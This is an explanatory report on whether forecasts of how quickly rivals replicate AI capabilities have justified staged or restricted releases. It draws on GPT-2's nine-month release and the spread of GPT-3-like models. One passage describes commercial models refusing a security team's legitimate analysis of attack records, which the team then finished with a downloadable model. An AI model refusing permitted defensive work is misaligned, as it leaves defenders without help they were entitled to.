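# How Reliable Predicted Diffusion Lags Have Been as a Justification for Staged AI Releases

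## What a predicted lag claims and how to check it

Staged release is the practice of releasing an AI system in steps, by model size, group of users or date, with time between steps to study risks and prepare for them. OpenAI made the idea widely known in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Developers have since restricted image generators, voice-cloning tools and models that find security flaws, often on the grounds that others will need time to build the same thing and that this time is useful. This argument relies on a forecast of the diffusion lag, the time between one developer showing a capability and another actor having a comparable one. The other actor may be a rival company, a spy agency or an individual with a laptop, so a forecast that is right about one can be badly wrong about another.

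Developers can restrict access to their systems to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted the generative systems they publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
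| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API access | A programming interface, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The trained parameters, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Parameters, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

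A closed model is available only through its developer's or a partner's service. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Wider access makes outside auditing easier and misuse harder to control, and releasing the weights can't be undone because nobody can recall the copies. The release window is the period when a developer restricts a capability before wider release.

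### The argument for waiting

New capabilities tend to appear first at the developers who spend most on computing, and then become cheaper to reproduce. Training a program to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to better chips and algorithms. They describe an access effect, where more actors can afford a given level of performance each year, and a performance effect, where the same improvements raise what the biggest spenders can do, so those spenders still tend to reach new capabilities first.

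Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the resulting gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Preparation need not involve AI, and could mean helping power companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Delaying a release or spotting the capability earlier lengthens the buffer. Toner does not expect restriction to hold for long, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise expect control over diffusion to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urge more work on reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread.

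Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) used this argument on 5 December 2026, when they announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and explained that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing research, which implies that others may find such weaknesses too, but they did not estimate how many months that would take. Outsiders also cannot work out how far apart the two companies' discoveries were, because the companies are withholding the exact timelines.

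The argument depends on five things being true. First, the people who might do harm lack the capability now. Second, the restriction keeps them from getting it for a while. Third, a defence exists. Fourth, defenders can build it and get it to everyone exposed before that period ends. Fifth, the harm they avoid outweighs the drawbacks of the delay. Any one of these can be false even if the other four are true.

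*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) catalogues many of the ways this can happen, as part of a framework for deciding when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers may discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, and some could not use it even if they had it. Secrecy therefore mainly hinders people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to find it. Software is relatively easy to fix, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Some viruses have no vaccine, and where no defence exists, waiting only postpones the harm.

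Delay has long been useful in computer security. By custom, someone who finds a software flaw gives the vendor 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, before publishing it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give three conditions for the custom to work: attackers do not yet know the flaw, the vendor patches it before they rediscover it, and users update before attackers can turn the published patch into an attack. AI makes all three harder to meet. Different actors can now find the same flaw cheaply with AI agents, and the time from patch to working attack has shrunk from days or weeks to hours. Landolt and colleagues still favour a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the capability early so that they can protect systems. In their model, defenders gain from being ahead of attackers but gain nothing when both sides receive the same strong tool together.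 The lead lasts only while attackers remain a model generation behind, so the case for this window also depends on a claim about the lag.

Withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability, and a state agency usually has more routes than a small hospital. After an intrusion in July 2026, the response team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models. The models refused the material as offensive, so the team finished the job on its own machines with a downloadable model, GLM 5.2. The obstacle was a safeguard on hosted models rather than a withheld model, and one incident can't show how often such refusals happen, but the defenders did lose time. This doesn't settle the matter in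 favour of release, because opportunists with few skills and little money have no other route either, and a restriction can still keep them out.

Commey also points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it makes anyone safer, which is a reason for caution when that company is the forecaster. Its willingness to wait is therefore weak evidence that waiting will help. Open release can be self-serving too, when it builds an ecosystem around a company's products and leaves others to deal with the harm from misuse.

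### How exclusivity ends

Exclusivity ends when someone else has a substitute: another system good enough for the same specific use, whether built independently, copied, leaked or stolen.

The most obvious route is independent replication, in which another developer trains its own model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of nine case studies by Ben Cottier, reserves "replication" for a model with the same architecture as the original and benchmark scores within 2% of it. Most of the early models in GPT-3's class don't meet this definition. They came from what Cottier calls incremental research, in which a team changes an existing method slightly and gets an equal or better result. The distinction hardly matters for judging a lag, because a second developer has the capability either way.

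A rival may also sell a hosted product. Anyone who can pay then has the capability, though the rival can monitor its customers and cut them off. Nobody has that control over the users of an open-weight equivalent. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can shorten the time needed to catch up, and a developer that opens a hosted service provides the outputs to train on.

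Models can also spread in ways their developers did not plan, through leaks and theft. In a leak, someone with legitimate access passes the files on. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the parameters, but by Solaiman's account, the parameters leaked 12 days after the hosted release. In a theft, an outsider takes the files, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Rethink Priorities found no sign up to 2022 that leaks or espionage had mattered for models like GPT-3, although a study of public sources would miss successful espionage.

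These routes run in parallel, and the fastest one determines the lag. In Commey's notation, an actor's time to a substitute is *T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …), with one term for each route. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success per year, their rates add. Suppose a rival would need two years on average to build a substitute and four years on average to steal one. The rates are 1/2 and 1/4 per year, which sum to 3/4, so the expected wait is 4/3 of a year, or 16 months. A forecaster who considered only building would have predicted 24 months. Real routes are not independent, since one published insight can speed up several rivals at once, but leaving out a route still makes the predicted lag too long.

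### Four dates, and three lags from one case

Because different actors arrive by different routes, no single date marks the end of exclusivity. Four dates cover most of what matters.

- The announcement starts the clock. The capability itself is usually older. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months.
- The first known private replication is the date on which another developer had an equal, whether or not it offered it to anyone. The word "known" is there because this date can move backwards years later. DeepMind dated its language model Gopher to December 2020 and published the paper on it in December 2021.
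- The first comparable rival service is the date on which users could get the capability from somebody else.
- The first downloadable equivalent that ordinary users can run needs both halves of the description. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it, but recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it. "Ordinary" means on a machine that an individual could buy or rent.

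In an invented case, a company called Alder announces a model in January 2030 that finds serious flaws in home routers. Alder gives access only to router makers and says others are about a year behind. In May, a rival laboratory trains an equally capable model but tells nobody until the following year. In October, a third company begins selling a hosted service of the same quality. In October 2031, an equally good downloadable model appears that runs on one graphics card.

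| Question | Lag | Alder's "about a year" was |
|---|---|---|
| When could another well-funded laboratory do it? | 4 months | 8 months too long |
| When could a paying customer get it elsewhere? | 9 months | 3 months too long |
| When could an individual run it unsupervised? | 21 months | 9 months too short |

Alder's critics will cite the four-month figure and its supporters the 21-month figure, and both will be reporting the record accurately. A spread this wide is realistic. For GPT-3, Rethink Priorities gives 7 months until DeepMind had a better model and 23 months until Meta offered an equally good one for download, and then only to researchers it approved.

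### Scoring the forecast

A forecast is numerical if it gives a date, a duration or a range, and it can then be judged right or wrong. It is implied if a reader has to infer it from a release schedule or from a phrase such as "others will soon follow". An implied forecast can only be judged more or less consistent with events, because it would be unfair to invent a number for the developer and then mark it wrong. The record also needs the forecaster's name, because a developer, a critic and an outside analyst have different things to gain, and the date of the forecast, because an explanation offered after the substitute has arrived is not a forecast.

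*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reviews old predictions that looked ten or more years ahead and shows that vague ones are hard to score. A 1972 prediction that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 can't, because it doesn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. "Competitors will catch up within months" is also too vague, because it doesn't specify which competitors, what they will catch up at, or how many months they will take. A version that could be scored is "By 1 January 2031 at least one other company will sell access to a model that finds half the flaws in this test set; probability 70%." The forecast needs a probability because a forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence and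 overconfident if she claimed 90%. Judging her skill also requires a baseline. If rivals took about a year to match each of the last three systems of the kind, predicting another year takes no special insight. Lag forecasts can at least be checked within months or a few years, sooner than the predictions Muehlhauser reviewed.

"Comparable" needs to be defined before anyone looks at the outcome. Cottier describes the 2% rule in the Rethink Priorities study as somewhat arbitrary, and Meta's model only just passed it, scoring about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks. A slightly stricter rule would have made the lag longer than 23 months. A test tied to use is better where one exists. Commey asks whether a substitute is adequate for a specified capability, so a model may count as a substitute for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

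The hardest distinction is between the observed lag, which anyone can calculate from the dates, and the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a substitute arrived than it would have without the restriction. If Alder's rival had begun training before the announcement and learned nothing from it, the rival would have finished in May regardless, so the counterfactual delay would be zero despite an observed lag of four months. For the downloadable model, the counterfactual delay depends on what Alder would otherwise have done. If Alder had published its parameters in January 2030, individuals would have had the capability at once, so the restriction accounts for all 21 months. If it had instead sold hosted access to everyone, someone might have distilled a downloadable copy by June 2031, in which case the restriction accounts for only four months.

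Cottier (2022), in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, says that multiple discovery, where two teams independently reach the same result, can help in judging such counterfactuals. In the Rethink Priorities summary, he estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and the research behind it, another actor would have taken six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. This is more a judgement than a measurement, and the interval is wide enough to support almost any release policy. He also found that publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up the models that followed. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be. A developer that announces a capability but withholds the system may therefore still give its best-equipped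 rivals the knowledge they lacked.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They think researchers should disregard the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. The same reasoning applies to release windows. If every laboratory waits only as long as it expects its rivals to wait, predictions of short lags become partly self-fulfilling.

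Even careful scoring does not correct for how the cases were selected. Muehlhauser complains that people who believe in long-range forecasting list famous hits and people who doubt it list famous misses. Release cases invite the same selective listing, since the best-known ones became known because a developer publicized its restraint or because a copy appeared embarrassingly soon. No list includes the systems at the closed end of Solaiman's range, whose existence is secret even from most of the developer's own staff. Commey compares five releases chosen to show different paths and accepts that they cannot yield frequencies. Recorded lags can also be biased in either direction. Undisclosed replications and undetected thefts make them too long, while dropping cases in which no substitute has yet appeared makes them too short. A restriction that has lasted 14 months without a known rival should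 therefore be recorded as "more than 14 months", not left blank.

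## GPT-2, 2019: nine months of staged release

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a user's text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned from 8 million web pages. It could keep a news story or essay coherent for a page or more, although a good sample usually took a few tries. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced the model, listed misleading news, impersonation and automated spam among the likely abuses. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

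In its February post, OpenAI said it was not releasing the full model, called this an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but gave no release schedule. In May it published a version with 355 million parameters, shared the two larger ones with selected partners and introduced the term "staged release". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a change of stance. OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August and said it planned to publish the largest "in a few months" unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind. It published the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the February announcement. The nine-month delay resulted from several separate decisions.

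### Forecasts made at the time

The February post stated a belief about diffusion but gave no numerical estimate. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work, and thought its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this". This implied a forecast that few others would publish a copy for a while. OpenAI does not seem to have had a private estimate either. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final account of the release, acknowledges that before the announcement OpenAI was "unsure whether and how quickly" other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems.

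In May, OpenAI listed the likelihood and timing of replication among the factors in its release decisions, alongside ease of use, evidence of misuse and demand for beneficial uses. It argued for publishing the 355-million-parameter version on the grounds that many actors could already train a similar model, so withholding it would offer little protection. It did not estimate how likely replication of the full model was, or how soon it might happen.

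Outsiders made more specific predictions. One day after the announcement, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, predicted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that replication by another organisation would probably take "at least a couple of months". Howard also estimated the cost. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors one month to train. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so it would need 80 processors for a month if faster methods offset longer training. Amazon rented out eight-processor servers for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Alternatively, a team could buy eight processors for around $20,000 and finish in ten months.

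Howard inferred from these prices that the restriction would mainly shut out small organisations. The actor he feared most, a foreign power trying to sway an election, could easily afford $100,000. He still saw some value in a couple of months' warning and ended up undecided about whether OpenAI should publish.

Two writers in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, took opposite sides on that question but agreed that OpenAI would not remain the only one with such a model. Hugh Zhang, who wanted OpenAI to publish, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that others replicate any discovery "in a matter of years, if not months" unless some outside force stops the research. If a delay was necessary, he wanted OpenAI to commit to a specific date. Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, supported withholding the model but still expected a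 copy online "within a few months", perhaps from people who wanted to spite OpenAI. He thought the benefit of withholding was that it made researchers and lawmakers discuss the problem early. He would have preferred a delay of a fixed number of months, but did not believe any particular number would give the law enough time to respond.

One estimate from inside OpenAI is easy to mistake for a diffusion lag. Jack Clark, its policy director, discussed the technology's use for propaganda in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). On how soon it would mature, he said "I'd give it one or two years". He was estimating when text generators would become good enough for disinformation, which is a different matter from when somebody would copy GPT-2. In Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019), he asked people to think about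 what such systems might do "in several years". (In 2024 Clark reflected that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record on timing, in an essay that Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes.)

If the danger was a year or more away, the February 2019 model was mostly a chance to rehearse staged release. Clark described it in much the same way to a US House committee that June. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) explains that OpenAI was "somewhat uncertain as to the threat" and had chosen caution partly to start a conversation about publication norms. Clark also told the committee that the diffusion of AI capabilities is hard to control by default because of developers' incentives, but he did not estimate how long diffusion would take.

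| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 14 February | Few organisations would publish a copy at first; no duration given | Consistent with events: no full-size copy was public until August |
| Howard, 15 February | At least a couple of months until another organisation replicated it | Not contradicted, but the first private replication has no public date |
| Zelikman | A copy online "within a few months" | A copy appeared about six months after the announcement, so this is right on a generous reading of "a few" |
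| Zhang | Replication within years, if not months | Months, but the range is too wide to test much |
| Clark, 14 February | Technology mature enough for disinformation in one or two years | Not a forecast of diffusion lag |

The only indication of probability any of these forecasters gave was the word "probably". Howard also gave only a minimum time, so replication after three months or ten years would have fit his prediction equally well. His cost estimate was more precise, and it proved more accurate than anyone's time estimate.

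### Who copied the model and who published

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or say when they succeeded, so the lag to the first private replication is known only to be shorter than about six months. Other groups may also have replicated the model. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to find out the status of replication efforts, because laboratories tend to keep results private until they publish.

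Several organisations that could have published large models held back. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news articles, but withheld its large versions. Hugging Face, then a developer of language software, decided not to release a large model of its own. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. By August, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model with the same design as GPT-2 and 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2.

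The best-known case of restraint is weaker evidence than it looks. On 6 June, 112 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, said he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) puts the work at around 200 hours and his own spending at €600 to €800. Google had given him free time on its specialised AI chips, on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. He had never worked with such chips or with a model of this design. He had already published what was then the largest public model of the GPT-2 type, slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version.

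A week later he decided against releasing the full-size model. An hour's conversation with Clark and two OpenAI researchers had not persuaded him. According to the extracts in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. He was persuaded that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers should already be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, even those that turn out to be mistaken.

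By that time Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) compares the two models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. On two other tests, his model's scores were more than twice and more than five times as high as GPT-2's. He did not think his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February. Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless count it as a replication. Leahy thought the faults were easy to fix and that the model could save somebody else computing time, so he did give something up by withholding it, but it was not equivalent to GPT-2. His case also shows that using the same model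 size and the same amount of hardware doesn't guarantee the same capability, which makes undocumented replications hard to count.

The first full-size copy that anyone could download appeared around 22 August, about 189 days after the announcement. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built it without previous experience in language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, reports perplexities similar to the original's on most test sets and values the computing at about $50,000. Howard had reached the same figure in February, before adding an allowance for mistakes.

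They took the code and most of the training settings from Grover, whose developers had withheld their large models but released the code. OpenAI's paper described how to assemble a similar collection of web pages from links that Reddit users had voted for. To convert text into the model's input format, they used a tool that OpenAI had released with the small versions. Google provided the computing, as it had for Leahy. Axios had described the necessary computing and data as beyond the reach of many less wealthy research organisations. That was true at market prices, but within six months Google had sponsored the computing for two teams of students. Howard had at least noted that Google gave computing time to researchers, but still treated $100,000 as the practical threshold for small organisations.

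Gokaslan and Cohen said they published their copy because other teams could repeat their work, so withholding it would protect nobody, and because large models were the best available tool for detecting text that such models had generated. Solaiman and colleagues add that the students wanted to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI's restriction was therefore part of the motive for the first public copy, much as Zelikman had expected. Salesforce then published CTRL, a large language model whose users can control its style and content, along with an analysis of the social implications. By November, OpenAI had acknowledged that others had released larger models than GPT-2 since August.

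### How much delay the restriction caused

It is unusually clear what would have happened if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-2. AI researchers at the time normally published their trained models, and OpenAI had a strong record of doing so. If it had done the same on 14 February, anyone could have downloaded the full model that day. The restriction therefore delayed access by the full 189 days until the Brown copy appeared for people who could not train their own model, and by a shorter, unknown period for the groups that replicated GPT-2 privately.

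Much of the longer delay came from other groups choosing not to publish. More than five had copies by August, and any of them could have ended the delay by publishing. OpenAI's forecast had allowed for this, since it concerned organisations that "may choose" to publish, not all those able to. But a lag that depends on goodwill can end as soon as one capable group disagrees, as the Brown students did when they published their copy.

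After 22 August, OpenAI could no longer justify withholding the full model on the grounds that only it had one, but it held the model back for another 75 days. In November it said it had continued with the plan because it wanted to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". Solaiman and colleagues also concede that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and published smaller versions, because motivated actors could replicate it.

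The capability that worried OpenAI was available even before the Brown release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news articles on a scale of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the improvement therefore came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI published in August. OpenAI cited the small remaining gap as a reason to release the full model. The full model was withheld for nine months, but a version nearly as good at producing credible fake news was available after about six.

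### Misuse and defences during the wait

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It sorted potential abusers by skill: curious or ideological amateurs, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as intelligence agencies. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding. They attribute this discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to the publicity around the announcement. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and no sign that anyone had begun writing software for a spam or phishing campaign.

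GPT-2's limited usefulness for propaganda explains this quiet more plausibly than the restriction, which kept the strongest model from amateurs for six months. The smaller models were public throughout, the August version was nearly as convincing as the full one, and the Brown copy had been online for 75 days when OpenAI reported in November. If GPT-2 had been a useful propaganda tool in 2019, some visible abuse of these models would have been likely. Solaiman and colleagues say that producing convincing messages consistently still required a lot of human supervision, and they expected an easy public interface to matter more than the model's files. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, had objected more simply in MIT Technology Review in February that people can easily write fake news without AI.

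The monitoring has a serious gap, because intelligence agencies don't discuss their plans on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and left most of the tracking of such groups to specialists. It also expected staged release to affect mainly the less skilled abusers. So the restriction delayed people who showed little ability to misuse the model, while those with the money and patience to run a campaign could train their own. The absence of visible misuse is weak evidence about whether that second group misused language models.

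Defenders made some progress during the nine months, but not enough to produce a reliable technical defence. In May, OpenAI published a simple detector and about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four model sizes, including the withheld ones. The detector correctly classified 88% of texts when the generated ones came from the smallest model, but only 74% when they came from the largest. By November a better detector reached about 95% for the largest. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in practical use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. A detector that wrongly flags one human-written post in 20 would flag 50,000 of every million such posts. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about the accounts posting the text.

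Critics argued that the restriction slowed research on countermeasures. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that it slowed this research more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output. The Grover team had evidence for this. A detector based on its largest model recognised text from Grover models 92% of the time. OpenAI's results partly contradict Cohen's claim. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a public model that analyses text without generating it, and RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 model of the same capacity. Researchers still needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train such a detector. OpenAI could publish these without the model, but did so only three months after the announcement. A developer that withholds a model to help defenders could provide samples on the first day.

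OpenAI gave four research organisations the larger models to study, under contracts that took extensive negotiation. The standard terms required progress reports every four weeks and gave OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript before submission. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI therefore knew what a determined group might do before it published the full model. It published the model anyway because the monitoring had not found anyone using GPT-2 this way.

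In August, Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that staged release achieved little for a model that was "very easily replicable" but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment". The two views are compatible. OpenAI had said in February that it wanted to give researchers more time for discussion, and researchers did use the time to discuss publication norms. The restriction had a weak basis from the start as a way of keeping the capability exclusive, because OpenAI had no estimate of how quickly others would catch up.

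### The cost since then

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become cheap enough for a hobbyist. Willison (2026) quotes January 2026 figures from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. OpenAI's original training run used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000, which is close to Howard's estimate of $50,000. Karpathy's program nanochat now trains a model that scores higher than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests, in about three hours on one rented server, for about $73. The cost of the run therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it halves roughly every nine months, about as long as OpenAI's staged release lasted. Neither run's cost includes the earlier experiments needed to find a recipe that works, and a higher test score doesn't guarantee more convincing fake news.

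## GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1: language models kept behind a paid service

OpenAI ended its staged release of GPT-2 by putting the full model online for anyone to download. With GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024, it sold access to the models and kept their weights (the trained parameters) private. Because these restrictions had no planned end, OpenAI didn't need to forecast when rivals would catch up, and it does not seem to have published such a forecast for any of the three. Other people did make such forecasts, and enough time has passed to score many of them.

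### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's prompt. The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, and two weeks later OpenAI opened a service that let approved customers send text to the model and get text back. In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Revenue would help pay for research. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer's access, which would not be possible once the customer had downloaded the weights.

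The safety reason came last in that list, but OpenAI acted on it. It reviewed each application before launch, favored products with a narrow purpose over ones that let anyone generate unlimited text, banned spam, harassment and disguised political campaigns, and kept a waiting list until November 2021. The commercial reason was at least as strong. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020), so a second company had the model within four months of the paper.

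None of the three reasons includes a predicted lag, but the misuse reason depends on one, because reviewing customers stops only people who cannot get a similar model elsewhere.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

The best evidence on GPT-3 is Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, which drew on about 500 hours of research and exchanges with some 30 experts. It includes nine case studies and a briefer survey of other models. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every word and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 needed. Parameter count alone would have been misleading, because the Chinese model PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3, at 207 billion, but so little training that Cottier was 90% confident it was clearly worse than GPT-3.

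| Model | Developer | Date | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020 | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | Anyone who signed up for the hosted service |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | October 2021 | Users of a hosted service |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Researchers whom Meta approved could download it |
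| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Anyone could download it |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu, China | August 2022 | Approved applicants could download it |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after 7 months. AI21 Labs was selling a similar one after about 14 months, while OpenAI still had a waiting list. Meta gave approved researchers an equally good model after 23 months. Anyone could download BLOOM after about 25 months, although Cottier thought it was slightly worse than GPT-3 on most tasks.

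Nine GPT-3-like models existed before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. Several groups had also been able to publish a copy of GPT-2 and chose not to, but money explains more of the restraint with GPT-3-like models. AI21 Labs' business was selling access. NVIDIA published its training code, which helps it sell chips, but not its trained model. *Publication decisions for large language models* (Cottier, 2022) found that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI also based their decisions partly on fear of misuse. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" for holding models back.

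People who downloaded BLOOM also needed the hardware and skills to run it. Its files took up 329 gigabytes, and the cheapest sensible way to use them was to rent a server with eight large processors for about $10 an hour. Cottier's *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy* estimates that such a server could generate 150 million English words a day for $240, compared with about $4,000 through OpenAI's service. So for heavy users, OpenAI's argument that the model cost too much to run stopped holding within about two years. Cottier guessed that 5,000 people had the skills to set BLOOM up, with a 90% interval from 100 to 45,000. When a reader asked why it should be so hard, he conceded that he might have underestimated how straightforward it was.

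### What slowed the copies and what sped them up

The main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 was computing power. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that trial runs and experiments brought the total to $49 million, with a 90% interval from $15 million to $130 million. Two years later, OPT-175B cost Meta much less, about $6 million in total, largely because Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Skilled people were the next scarcest resource. Data was cheap by comparison, at around $660,000 for the raw text.

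DeepMind made copying even cheaper in March 2022, when it published the finding behind its model Chinchilla, that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Training takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. GPT-3 used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Cottier calculated from DeepMind's formula that a model with 15 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size, should do as well if trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. This would take about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many as GPT-3. Meta soon confirmed this almost exactly with a model discussed below.

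Published tools also helped. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software, which grew out of a model based on GPT-2, was used to build OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and BLOOM. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which data, software and partial results spread first and make the closed model easier to replicate. Secrecy about such things mostly held back the weaker groups. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective trying to replicate GPT-3, by two months. EleutherAI never succeeded, even with free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave.

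The strongest rivals benefited mainly from the news that GPT-3 worked. Cottier tried to estimate when the field would have expected such a model without that news. The trend in training computation pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. The same trend adjusted for unusually large projects pointed to July 2020 (2 months after), and one researcher's remark to May 2021 (12 months after). He weighted these estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives an average of 11 months. DeepMind finished Gopher about four months before that expected date. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months each, with an interval of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a Gopher researcher, remembered a smaller effect. He said DeepMind had already begun to build larger models and GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

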